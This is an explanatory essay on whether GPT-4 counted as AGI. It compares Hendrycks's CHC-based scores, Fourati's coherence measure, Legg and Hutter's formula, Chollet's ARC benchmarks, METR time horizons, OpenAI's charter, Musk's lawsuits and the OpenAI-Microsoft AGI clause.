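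GPT-4's zero for reasoning is compatible with a fair amount of reasoning ability, because many of the points depend on passing a threshold, and the zero means only that GPT-4 passed none of them. For induction, Hendrycks and colleagues used two private sets of Raven's matrices, which are puzzles about finding the missing piece of a pattern of shapes. A machine below the human median gets no points, one between the median and the 90th percentile gets half, and one above that gets them all. A machine at the 45th percentile would therefore get the same zero as one that answered at random.

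It is also slightly inconsistent with GPT-3's success on Webb's similar puzzles. Those used digits, while Hendrycks's team described shapes in words, and a language model may handle digits better. That would itself be a weakness, since a person who understands the pattern can usually recognize it in either form.

The zero for vision is more doubtful. Hendrycks and colleagues write that GPT-4 could not perceive images, but OpenAI's technical report describes a model that takes images as input. Their rating was presumably of the text-only version, the only one available to the public at launch. Under their rules, doing well at one visual task, such as captioning pictures, is worth two points. A GPT-4 with image input might have scored 29%, or slightly more if it also gained points for remembering pictures.

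So the 27% figure is less exact than it looks. Hendrycks and colleagues give no margin of error, and they say that the tests vary in precision and that others could grade the same model and reach their own estimates.

Hendrycks and colleagues have not applied their scale to newer models, and in August 2026 their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, but neither gave a definition or a threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes.

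### Who would score 100%?

The table has no row for human results. Burnell and colleagues say that existing attempts to measure AGI also lack robust comparisons with human performance.

A typical university graduate would probably not get 100%. Full marks for mathematics require competition-level algebra and geometry and some multivariable calculus, and full marks for induction require scoring in the top tenth of the population. A good lawyer who had forgotten her calculus would lose points on both. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and say that 100% represents someone "highly proficient" across everything tested, not just someone with a degree.

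Hendrycks and colleagues give one point for producing short videos, such as one of a bear catching a fish, which nobody can do without equipment. They acknowledge that people usually need tools to show others a complicated picture they have in mind, but they keep the task as a stand-in for imagination.

Helen Keller was deaf and blind from early childhood, yet she graduated from college and wrote a dozen books. If the tests were applied literally, she would lose all 20 points for vision and hearing and another eight for working memory involving sounds and images, so she could not score more than 72%. Nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. So a score of 100% may be enough for general intelligence, but it can't be necessary, and some of the points GPT-4 missed are weak evidence about whether it was AGI.

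### What other weights would do

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth and to avoid assuming that one ability matters more than another in a machine. They add that other weights could be reasonable. The totals below use their scores with different weights.

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal weights | 27% | 57% |
| Vision and hearing left out, the other eight equal | 34% | 59% |
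| Double weight for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics | 35% | 66% |
| Only those three abilities | 60% | 97% |
| Double weight for reasoning and memory storage | 23% | 53% |
| A quarter each for reasoning and memory storage, the rest shared equally | 17% | 49% |

The figure in the second row is GPT-4's 27 points divided by the 80 available without vision and hearing. Also leaving out the eight points for working memory involving sounds and images would give 27 out of 72, or 37.5%, which is perhaps the fairest figure for a model that worked only with text.

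Some choices about how to divide up abilities have little effect on GPT-4's score. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* lists storing and retrieving long-term memories as one broad ability. Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two, which gives long-term memory twice the weight. Merging the two would raise GPT-4's total only to 28%.

Changing the weights of the ten abilities can change GPT-4's score a lot, but it can't make GPT-4 AGI on this definition. A weighted average is never higher than its highest component, and GPT-4's best result was 80%, for general knowledge. The choice of weights matters more for GPT-5, which got full marks for two abilities, because somebody who cared only about those two could declare it AGI.

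### Whether a theory of people fits a machine

The categories of CHC theory, like *g*, exist because certain test scores rise and fall together in people, and they may not do so in machines. In people, scores on reasoning tests such as Raven's matrices are good predictors of scores on other tests. Hendrycks and colleagues say this may not hold for AI, and give that as a reason for weighting the categories equally. It is also a reason to doubt the categories themselves. If ability at one kind of induction puzzle doesn't predict ability at another in a language model, then "induction" may not name a single ability that the model has or lacks.

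*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory behind the method from the way it is applied to AI. The theory is older than the argument about AGI and wasn't designed to produce a verdict on GPT-4, which counts in its favour. But people interested in AI recently chose how to adapt the tests, weight them and set a pass mark, and the evidence for the theory doesn't support those choices. Morris and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that psychologists' tests might not be valid for computers and needed to be checked.

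Speed is hard to compare between people and models. A person's reaction time depends on their nervous system. GPT-4's depended partly on how many chips OpenAI gave it and on the user's internet connection, so the same model could score higher in a better data centre. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties partly for this reason, and suggest measuring it separately.

Using CHC theory to find out where GPT-4 fell short of people seems justified, because asking whether a machine is at *human* level requires comparing it with humans, and the theory is the best-tested list of what human minds can do. But this doesn't show that a machine must have every ability on the list, or have it in the human form, to count as generally intelligent. Burnell and colleagues think some parts of human cognition probably won't matter for machines, and that machines will probably have abilities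 people lack.

The disagreement matters in practice when a machine can work around a weakness. A model with no lasting memory can keep notes in a file, and one that makes up facts can use a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", which hide a missing ability without supplying it, and they switch off external tools for the memory tests. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any tools its makers have built in, though they admit this is a bit like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. GPT-4 with a good tool for keeping notes might therefore pass a memory test under Burnell's framework but fail it under Hendrycks's.

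### What an average hides

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting all ten scores, not just the total, because a machine could score 90% overall and still have no long-term memory. They compare such a machine to a person with amnesia.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic itself is wrong. An ordinary average lets strengths make up for gaps. Fourati replaces it with a family of averages that do so less and less, the generalised means. With each ability scored from 0 to 100 as *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, the formula is

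((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. When *p* is ½, the formula averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result. If there were just two abilities, a machine with 50 on both would still score 50, but one with 100 and 0 would drop from 50 to 25, because the average of 10 and 0 is 5, which squares to 25. GPT-4's total falls in the same way from 27% to about 15%, or 16% by Fourati's own figures. As *p* approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, so any one of GPT-4's four zeros is enough to bring its total down to practically nothing.

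Fourati then averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. He points out that 7% is close to GPT-4's score of roughly 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. This is a weak argument, because percentages on two unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

The new formula has problems too. It is very sensitive to zeros, and GPT-4's zero for reasoning is partly due to where the pass marks were set. It would also give Helen Keller an extremely low score, because she was deaf and blind. Using it can't change the verdict on GPT-4, because every average in the family reaches 100% only if all ten abilities do. The choice of average affects only how far GPT-4 seems to have been from AGI.

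Fourati is right that some gaps are worse than others, but no formula that treats all ten abilities alike can show which. A deaf person can learn a profession, but it is much harder to see how something that can't retain anything new could do so, however well it does on everything else.

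## The ability to learn new tasks

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the ability to store new memories the same weight as each of nine other abilities. Other researchers think intelligence is mostly the ability to learn. They define it by how well a machine copes with unfamiliar settings, or how quickly it picks up new skills, and give little credit for what it can already do. Much of GPT-4's strength was its existing knowledge, so these definitions are hard for it to meet.

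### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed about 70 definitions of intelligence into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *Universal Intelligence* expresses this definition as a formula.

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a dog or a program. After each action it receives an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well it is doing. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, sees the coins land, and keeps them if the guess was right. A player who notices that the coins are biased can change the guess and earn more. The formula adds up how well the agent does in every possible environment of this kind:

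Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over all environments *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent, and Υ(*π*) is its intelligence.
- *μ* is one environment, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity.
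- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Suppose there were only three environments. In the first, the agent earns a reward by pressing the left button. In the second, it earns one by alternating between left and right. The third is chess. The complexities and rewards below are invented, and real chess would need a much longer program.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess program earns | Simple learner earns | Learner that remembers its last move earns |
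|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press left | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Alternate | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chess | 12 bits | 1/4096 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.0002** | **0.128** | **0.141** |

The chess program plays perfectly, but a learner that can barely do anything has a total about 500 times higher. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very simple program that keeps track of which actions have led to rewards.

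Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next, although a complicated formula fits all four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor. Complexity also depends somewhat on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for chess would make chess one of the simplest environments in the table. Legg and Hutter reply that the difference is small for any reasonable language.

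Nobody can compute an agent's score, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method can compute the complexity of even one. Proving that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can tell which of the long-running ones will ever stop. Legg and Hutter accept this because they wanted a definition, not a practical test. They compare their definition to that of a random sequence as one with no pattern, which is useful even though nobody can check for every pattern.

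The formula gives a scale but no threshold for AGI, so we can't use it to decide whether GPT-4 qualified. It also doesn't establish where people fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans may not score very high, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses.

But the formula does suggest which evidence about GPT-4 should count. A program that simulated a bar exam would have to contain a good deal of American law, so it would be very long and the exam would have almost no weight. The ability to notice simple patterns and use them to earn rewards would count for much more. GPT-4 could do some of this within a conversation, so it would almost certainly rank above Deep Blue, but it would do badly in any environment where the agent has to remember more than a few thousand words.

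### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, objected to judging machines' intelligence by their skills. He pointed out that developers can give a program as much skill at a task as they like, by building in knowledge of the task or by training on enough examples. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used some general ability to learn it, and we can infer that they are intelligent. We can't infer this about a chess program. Nor can we infer it from GPT-4's skill at law, because its training involved far more text than any law student could read.

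Chollet instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Three things affect how impressive a newly acquired skill is:

- *priors*, the knowledge the system started with
- *experience*, the amount of practice or data it had
- *generalisation difficulty*, how much the new situations differ from the ones it practised on

For example, suppose two people who have never played cards each practise bridge for ten hours and then play against strangers who bid in an unfamiliar way. If one does much better, that is good evidence that she is better at learning this kind of thing. The evidence would be much weaker if she had practised for a thousand hours and the other for ten.

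Chollet says that he wanted a definition researchers could use, and that his is not the "one true" definition of intelligence. To measure intelligence in this sense, he made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of 1,000 puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid.

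In one puzzle, the "before" grids contain grey shapes. In the "after" grids, the two-cell shapes are green, the three-cell shapes are red, and the four-cell shapes are blue. The solver then gets a new grid of grey shapes to colour in.

ARC is designed to control for priors and experience. The puzzles contain no words or cultural symbols, and require only knowledge that some psychologists think is innate in humans, such as that the world contains objects and that small numbers can be added. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to old puzzles shouldn't help much with new ones.

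### How GPT-4 did on ARC

In *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023), Xu, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 400 puzzles in ARC's public training set. It solved 81, or about 20%. GPT-4 could not yet take images through OpenAI's API, so the researchers typed out each grid row by row, with a colour word for each cell.

They also looked closely at 50 of the easier puzzles, all of which a fairly simple search program had already solved. With two similar puzzles and their step-by-step solutions in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 13 of the 50. It gave the correct reasoning for only three of those 13.

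Part of the problem was the format. A vertical line is obviously one object when you look at a grid, but when you type out the grid row by row, the line's cells end up far apart. GPT-4 did much worse when Xu and colleagues rotated puzzles so that horizontal objects became vertical. When they used another program to list the objects in each grid, GPT-4 solved 23 of the 50 puzzles. So the 20% figure probably understates how well GPT-4 could work out rules. But picking out objects is one of the abilities that ARC tests, and in the last experiment another program did that for GPT-4.

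*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) compares GPT-4 with people on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles designed to be easy for people. Each puzzle involves a simple concept, such as inside and outside. GPT-4 solved 33% of the puzzles when given detailed instructions, one solved example and three guesses at each puzzle. People, who also had three guesses, solved 91%.

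GPT-4 did worse when the puzzles were given as images. On the 48 simplest puzzles, people solved 95%, GPT-4 solved up to 69% as text, and the version with image input solved at most 25%.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, argues more harshly that without extra reasoning when they answer, language models like GPT-4 can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data, and can't handle even simple tasks that are new. This is hard to reconcile with the 81 puzzles that GPT-4 solved, unless they were in its training data. Some may have been, because the puzzles had been online since 2019. A safer conclusion is that GPT-4 had some ability to work out new rules, but much less than most adults have.

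### How later models did

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4's successor, scored only 5% on a set of ARC puzzles that the foundation keeps off the internet. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* describes a way of using the model that scored much higher, about 50%, on public puzzles. GPT-4o wrote thousands of short programs for each puzzle, and only those that reproduced the examples were kept. The result is impressive, but this kind of brute force counts for little under Chollet's definition.

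The big improvement came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles, at about $27 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

The foundation then made harder tests. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format as the original ARC, now known as ARC-AGI-1, but its puzzles take people about five minutes on average instead of 30 seconds. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won the competition in December 2026 with 91.25%.

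ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The scoring rule divides the number of moves a human needs by the number the player needs, then squares the result. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the example of an AI that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 and so scores 1%, not 10%. At launch, no leading model scored above 0.37%.

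The table shows how quickly this changed. The 2026 figures come mostly from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Tested | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | – | – |
| o3 (early version) | December 2024 | 75.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7%, or 99.9% with its reasoning kept between moves |
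| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% with its reasoning kept between moves |

The March and autumn ARC-AGI-3 scores are not quite on the same scale. ARC Prize originally compared machines with the second-best person who tried each game, but it found that this depended too much on luck and switched to a more typical player (*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*). The change can't account for much of the rise from under 1% to nearly 100%.

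It is less clear how much of the progress comes from better learning. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that companies have probably trained their models on huge numbers of puzzles like those in the first two versions, whether or not they meant to. For example, Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or given the numbering.

There is similar doubt about Claude Opus 5. Its improvement over its predecessor was much smaller on a private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

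A narrow system can also do well on ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a tiny network, trained only on ARC data, that solved about 76% of the public test puzzles. The network couldn't write a sentence. This supports the worry in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that ARC may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

A high score on ARC isn't enough for AGI, and the ARC Prize Foundation agrees. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reports that GPT-6 needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. It does not claim that GPT-6 is AGI, because the games are far simpler and more predictable than the real world.

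A low score is more informative than a high one. If AGI must be able to acquire any skill that people can, a system that fails at puzzles most people find easy is not AGI. GPT-4 failed at such puzzles, so it was not AGI by this definition.

### Learning that lasts for one conversation

People who think GPT-4 was AGI can reply that it did learn. Whenever it solved a new ARC puzzle, it picked up a rule from a few examples and applied it to a new case. Its weights didn't change, but it isn't obvious why that should matter. If someone is taught a card game in the afternoon and plays it well in the evening, we say she has learned it without asking what happened in her brain.

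Chollet's own definition gives this reply some support. For simplicity, his formal version assumes that a system starts each new task with a blank memory, so a system could score well under it while forgetting every task as soon as it ended.

He also distinguishes an intelligent system from the "skill programs" it produces. A procedure that trains networks to play games is an intelligent system, and a chess network it trains is a skill program. GPT-4 could be seen as only a skill program, since OpenAI's training produced it. It could also be seen as an intelligent system, because Chollet counts a program that looks at an ARC puzzle and produces a solution as one, and GPT-4 did something like that, though not very well.

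The bigger problem is that GPT-4 could learn so little in one conversation. Its limit of about 6,000 words, including its own replies, was plenty for the rules of a card game but not for a year of organic chemistry or an electrician's apprenticeship. People learn such things over months by building on what they learned before. GPT-4 couldn't do this, and any notes from earlier conversations would have counted toward the same limit.

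Tests of a later model show how much memory can matter even within a single task. When the foundation tested GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-3, the software discarded the model's reasoning after every move, and the model scored 7.8%. OpenAI then ran the model with settings that kept its reasoning and summarised older material when space ran out, and reported a score of 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet accepted such settings as fair, provided they are available to all users and nobody designed them for the benchmark.

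This suggests that a model with a good enough working memory can learn a lot without any change to its weights, which supports the general claim that in-context learning is real learning. It adds little to the case for GPT-4, because GPT-4 had a small working memory and was poor at working out new rules even when the examples fitted easily in that memory.

### Whether slow learning matters

There is also a more basic objection to defining intelligence as efficient learning. Suppose two surgeons are equally good, including with unusual patients, but one trained for six years and the other for sixteen. The first is the faster learner, but it would be strange to say that only she operates intelligently. Similarly, GPT-4's training took an enormous amount of text, but this doesn't make its answers less intelligent.

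*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) says that efficient learning is clearly one sign of intelligence, but doubts that it covers everything people ordinarily mean by the word.

Someone who agrees with Chollet could answer that a surgeon's skill differs from a machine's because it comes with an ability to adapt. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reprogrammed it. This is a good reason not to call Deep Blue intelligent, but a weaker argument against GPT-4, which could at least try to follow new rules if somebody explained them.

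The objection seems right about past learning. How long a system took to acquire its skills is useful evidence when we can't test the system properly, but it matters little once we can. This answers only one complaint against GPT-4, though, because the ability to learn something new is also part of what a finished system can do. The slower surgeon can still learn a new operation next year and remember how to do it the year after. GPT-4 could learn only what fitted into one conversation, and the ARC results suggest that it was much worse than most people even at that.

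## Economically valuable work, and the lawsuit that called GPT-4 AGI

OpenAI's April 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This definition is based only on the work a machine can do, not on how it learns. OpenAI wrote it to explain its mission, but the term "AGI" also appeared in its contracts with Microsoft, where a lot of money depended on it. In 2024, Elon Musk asked a court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI.

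### GPT-4 and the charter

The charter's definition requires a system to work largely without supervision and to do most paid work better than people do.

GPT-4 was not very autonomous. On its own it only produced text in reply to text, so it couldn't open a file or send an email. A developer could connect it to software that ran its commands and returned the results, and it could then attempt a whole job, such as fixing a bug in a program. But it usually failed unless the job was very short.

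Whether GPT-4 outperformed humans depends on the measure and on which humans it is compared with. It could write a decent business letter in seconds for a few cents, faster and more cheaply than any person could, and the letter was probably better than most adults would write. For paid work, though, the natural comparison is with people who do the job for a living, and GPT-4 did much less well against them. OpenAI described the model in its technical report as less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with outperforming them at most work.

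The word "most" is the biggest problem for GPT-4. The charter doesn't specify whether to count jobs, hours or wages, or whether to include physical work. If physical work counts, GPT-4 could not meet the definition, because it could not cook, drive, lay bricks or lift a patient out of bed.

GPT-4 would still struggle if only work at a computer counted. An accountant might spend ten minutes explaining a tax rule to a client, which GPT-4 could often do well. But she also spends weeks preparing the client's accounts, going through hundreds of documents, noticing that some receipts are missing, asking for them, and remembering the answer when it arrives. GPT-4 could do tasks from many jobs but very few whole jobs.

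### How long a task GPT-4 could finish

METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do on their own, has measured how long a task GPT-4 could complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the group timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's *50% time horizon* is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

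To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *h* were 3.5 minutes and *β* were 1 (a value chosen only to keep the sums easy), the model would complete a third of seven-minute tasks and about 9% of 35-minute tasks.

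METR (2026) estimates the horizon of the original GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. METR's estimate from an earlier set of tasks was 5.4 minutes. On the newer set, OpenAI's o3 reached about two hours, GPT-5 about three and a half, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, more than five.

The figure for GPT-4 is less certain than those decimals suggest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of METR's work, puts it at 4 minutes. It also finds that the time a task takes humans is a good guide overall to how hard it is for AI, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes, a range that includes GPT-4's horizon. Still, all of these estimates are far below a day's work.

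A horizon of a few minutes refers to how long the tasks would take a person, and GPT-4 was usually much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that horizons probably differ enormously between fields. For example, GPT-4 might well have translated a document that would take a translator an hour.

Most of METR's other caveats suggest that GPT-4 is less capable at real work than its time horizon implies. The people METR timed were new to each project, so someone who already knew the code would have finished sooner. The tasks also had clear instructions and results that a computer could check. Real jobs tend to involve other people and vaguer goals, and METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks. For these reasons, METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

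The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to measuring what the charter describes. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often reviewers judge the result to be at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% at high effort.

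GPT-4 was two and a half years older than the agents in the first test, so it would presumably have scored close to zero. Even Fable 5.2 scores below half, and the index is an easier standard than the charter because it leaves out physical work and only requires an agent to match the professional, not outperform them.

### Musk's first lawsuit

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it tens of millions of dollars. On 29 February 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in a California state court. His *Complaint* (2024) alleged that Musk, Altman and Brockman had made a "Founding Agreement" that OpenAI would be a non-profit developing AGI for the benefit of humanity and would make its technology public unless safety required otherwise. Musk argued that OpenAI broke this agreement when it kept GPT-4's design secret and licensed the model to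 Microsoft.

OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020. According to Musk, the licence covered only OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technology, and OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI. So if GPT-4 was AGI, Microsoft had no right to it, although Microsoft had already built it into its Office software.

Musk did not trust the board to decide this fairly. It had fired Altman in November 2023 and taken him back within days, and most of its members then left. Musk alleged that Altman had picked their replacements with Microsoft's approval, that they knew little about AI, and that they had every reason to delay declaring AGI. He therefore asked the court to rule that GPT-4 and Q*, a secret OpenAI project that Reuters had reported on, were AGI and outside the licence.

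The *Complaint* cited three exam results to show that GPT-4 reasoned better than the average person:

- the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, for lawyers
- the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, an admission test for graduate school
- 77% on the Advanced Sommelier exam, for wine experts

The figures came from tests that OpenAI ran itself. They are weak evidence that GPT-4 could do the jobs. A sommelier, for example, has to taste wine and serve it to customers, and GPT-4 could do neither.

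Musk's lawyers also changed the definition. They wrote that GPT-4 was "superior to humans on a wide variety of economically valuable tasks." They replaced the charter's "most" with "a wide variety" and "work" with "tasks", and they left out "highly autonomous". Elsewhere the *Complaint* describes AGI as "a machine having intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human", which is close to the permissive definition that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig defended. GPT-4 has a much better claim to be AGI in that sense than in the charter's.

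The other main piece of evidence was Microsoft's "Sparks" paper. It had some force because Microsoft's own researchers had described GPT-4 as an early version of AGI, even though the company stood to lose if it was AGI. But in the sentence that Musk's lawyers quoted, the researchers also called GPT-4 "still incomplete". The lawyers conceded in the *Complaint* that models like GPT-4 still had limitations, such as being unable to go back and revise what they had written, and suggested that Q* might be a clearer example of AGI.

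Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI called the lawsuit "frivolous" and "incoherent". Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* says the charter's definition leaves a lot of room for interpretation, but still describes the claim about GPT-4 as contentious. The charter's vagueness would help that claim only if GPT-4 were a borderline case, and it was not close to being one.

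### The federal lawsuit and the verdict

Musk dropped this lawsuit and filed another in federal court on 5 August 2024. The new one was nearly twice as long and accused OpenAI of racketeering, according to 6abc's *Elon Musk files new lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said the previous suit "lacked teeth" (quoted in Engadget's *Elon Musk drags OpenAI into federal court*).

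The federal *Complaint* (2024) kept the claim about GPT-4 and extended it to GPT-4T, GPT-4o and OpenAI's next models, but the claim was now a fallback. Musk mainly asked the court to declare Microsoft's licence void, and to rule on AGI only if the licence was valid. The passage about GPT-4 no longer cited exam scores and relied on the "Sparks" paper.

The new filing was not very consistent about AGI either. It claimed that OpenAI had "reached the threshold of AGI", but also that Microsoft, with its access to OpenAI's research, was a "short walk" from developing a "complete" AGI system, which suggests that GPT-4 was not yet one.

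The same document states that the defendants denied that GPT-4 and its successors were AGI, and that OpenAI's board had never found that the company had reached AGI. OpenAI had a financial reason to deny that GPT-4 was AGI, because admitting it would have endangered its deal with Microsoft. But the denial also fits the charter's ordinary meaning and the evidence about what GPT-4 could do.

By May 2025 Musk was no longer asking for a ruling on AGI. The *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) lists 21 claims, including fraud and violations of competition law, but its requests to the court don't mention GPT-4's status. Microsoft was now a defendant, and Musk's own AI company, xAI, had joined him as a plaintiff.

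The case went to trial in Oakland in 2026. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) explains that the court therefore did not have to fully examine whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments. Musk called the outcome a technicality and said he would appeal.

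According to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), the jury found that any harm to Musk had happened before the cut-off dates for the three claims, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022. OpenAI didn't release GPT-4 until March 2023, so the verdict is not evidence for or against the view that GPT-4 was AGI.

### How the contracts defined AGI

OpenAI announced in 2019 that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that such a contract needs a more concrete test of AGI than the charter's. Two companies can't easily agree on whether a system does "most economically valuable work", especially if one of them loses its rights when the answer is yes.

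The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI in terms of profit in an unpublished agreement the year before. Under the agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could earn the maximum profit that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, which was about $100 billion.

If that report is right, Musk's request had a problem he may not have known about. Even if a judge had agreed with him that GPT-4 was AGI in the charter's sense, Microsoft could have replied that its contract defined AGI differently, and that GPT-4 was nowhere near earning $100 billion.

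Until October 2025, OpenAI could declare AGI by itself, as TechRadar notes. Under the new terms the companies agreed that month, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (Microsoft, 2025). The declaration also mattered less, because Microsoft's rights to models and products now lasted until 2032 and included models developed after AGI.

If the panel had verified AGI, Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would have ended then or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI also had to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to resist, which is probably why they wanted outsiders to decide.

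This arrangement lasted about six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would keep its licence until 2032, but no longer exclusively. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes these words to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. The full contract isn't public, but the announcement doesn't mention the panel, and none of the terms it describes depend on AGI. A ruling that GPT-4 was AGI would now probably make little difference to Microsoft.

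OpenAI also seems to have lost some interest in the term "AGI". Altman published new principles for the company at about the same time, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes them as focusing less on AGI than the 2018 charter did.

### Whether an economic definition measures intelligence

One objection to economic definitions is that they measure how widely people adopt a machine, not how intelligent it is. This seems clearly right about the $100 billion test. OpenAI had a working version of GPT-4 for months before releasing it. The model earned almost nothing in that time, and it did not become more intelligent when customers started paying for it. If a competitor had then given away an equally good model, OpenAI's profits would have collapsed without any change in GPT-4's abilities.

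The objection applies less to the charter, because its definition depends on whether a system *outperforms* people, not on whether anyone uses it. Suppose a machine reads X-rays better than any radiologist, but no hospital uses it because the law requires a doctor to read every X-ray. The machine still outperforms humans at that job. The objection does apply to people who cite sales or user numbers as evidence that a system meets the definition. Companies may avoid a good system because of the law or habit, and may buy a mediocre one because it is cheap.

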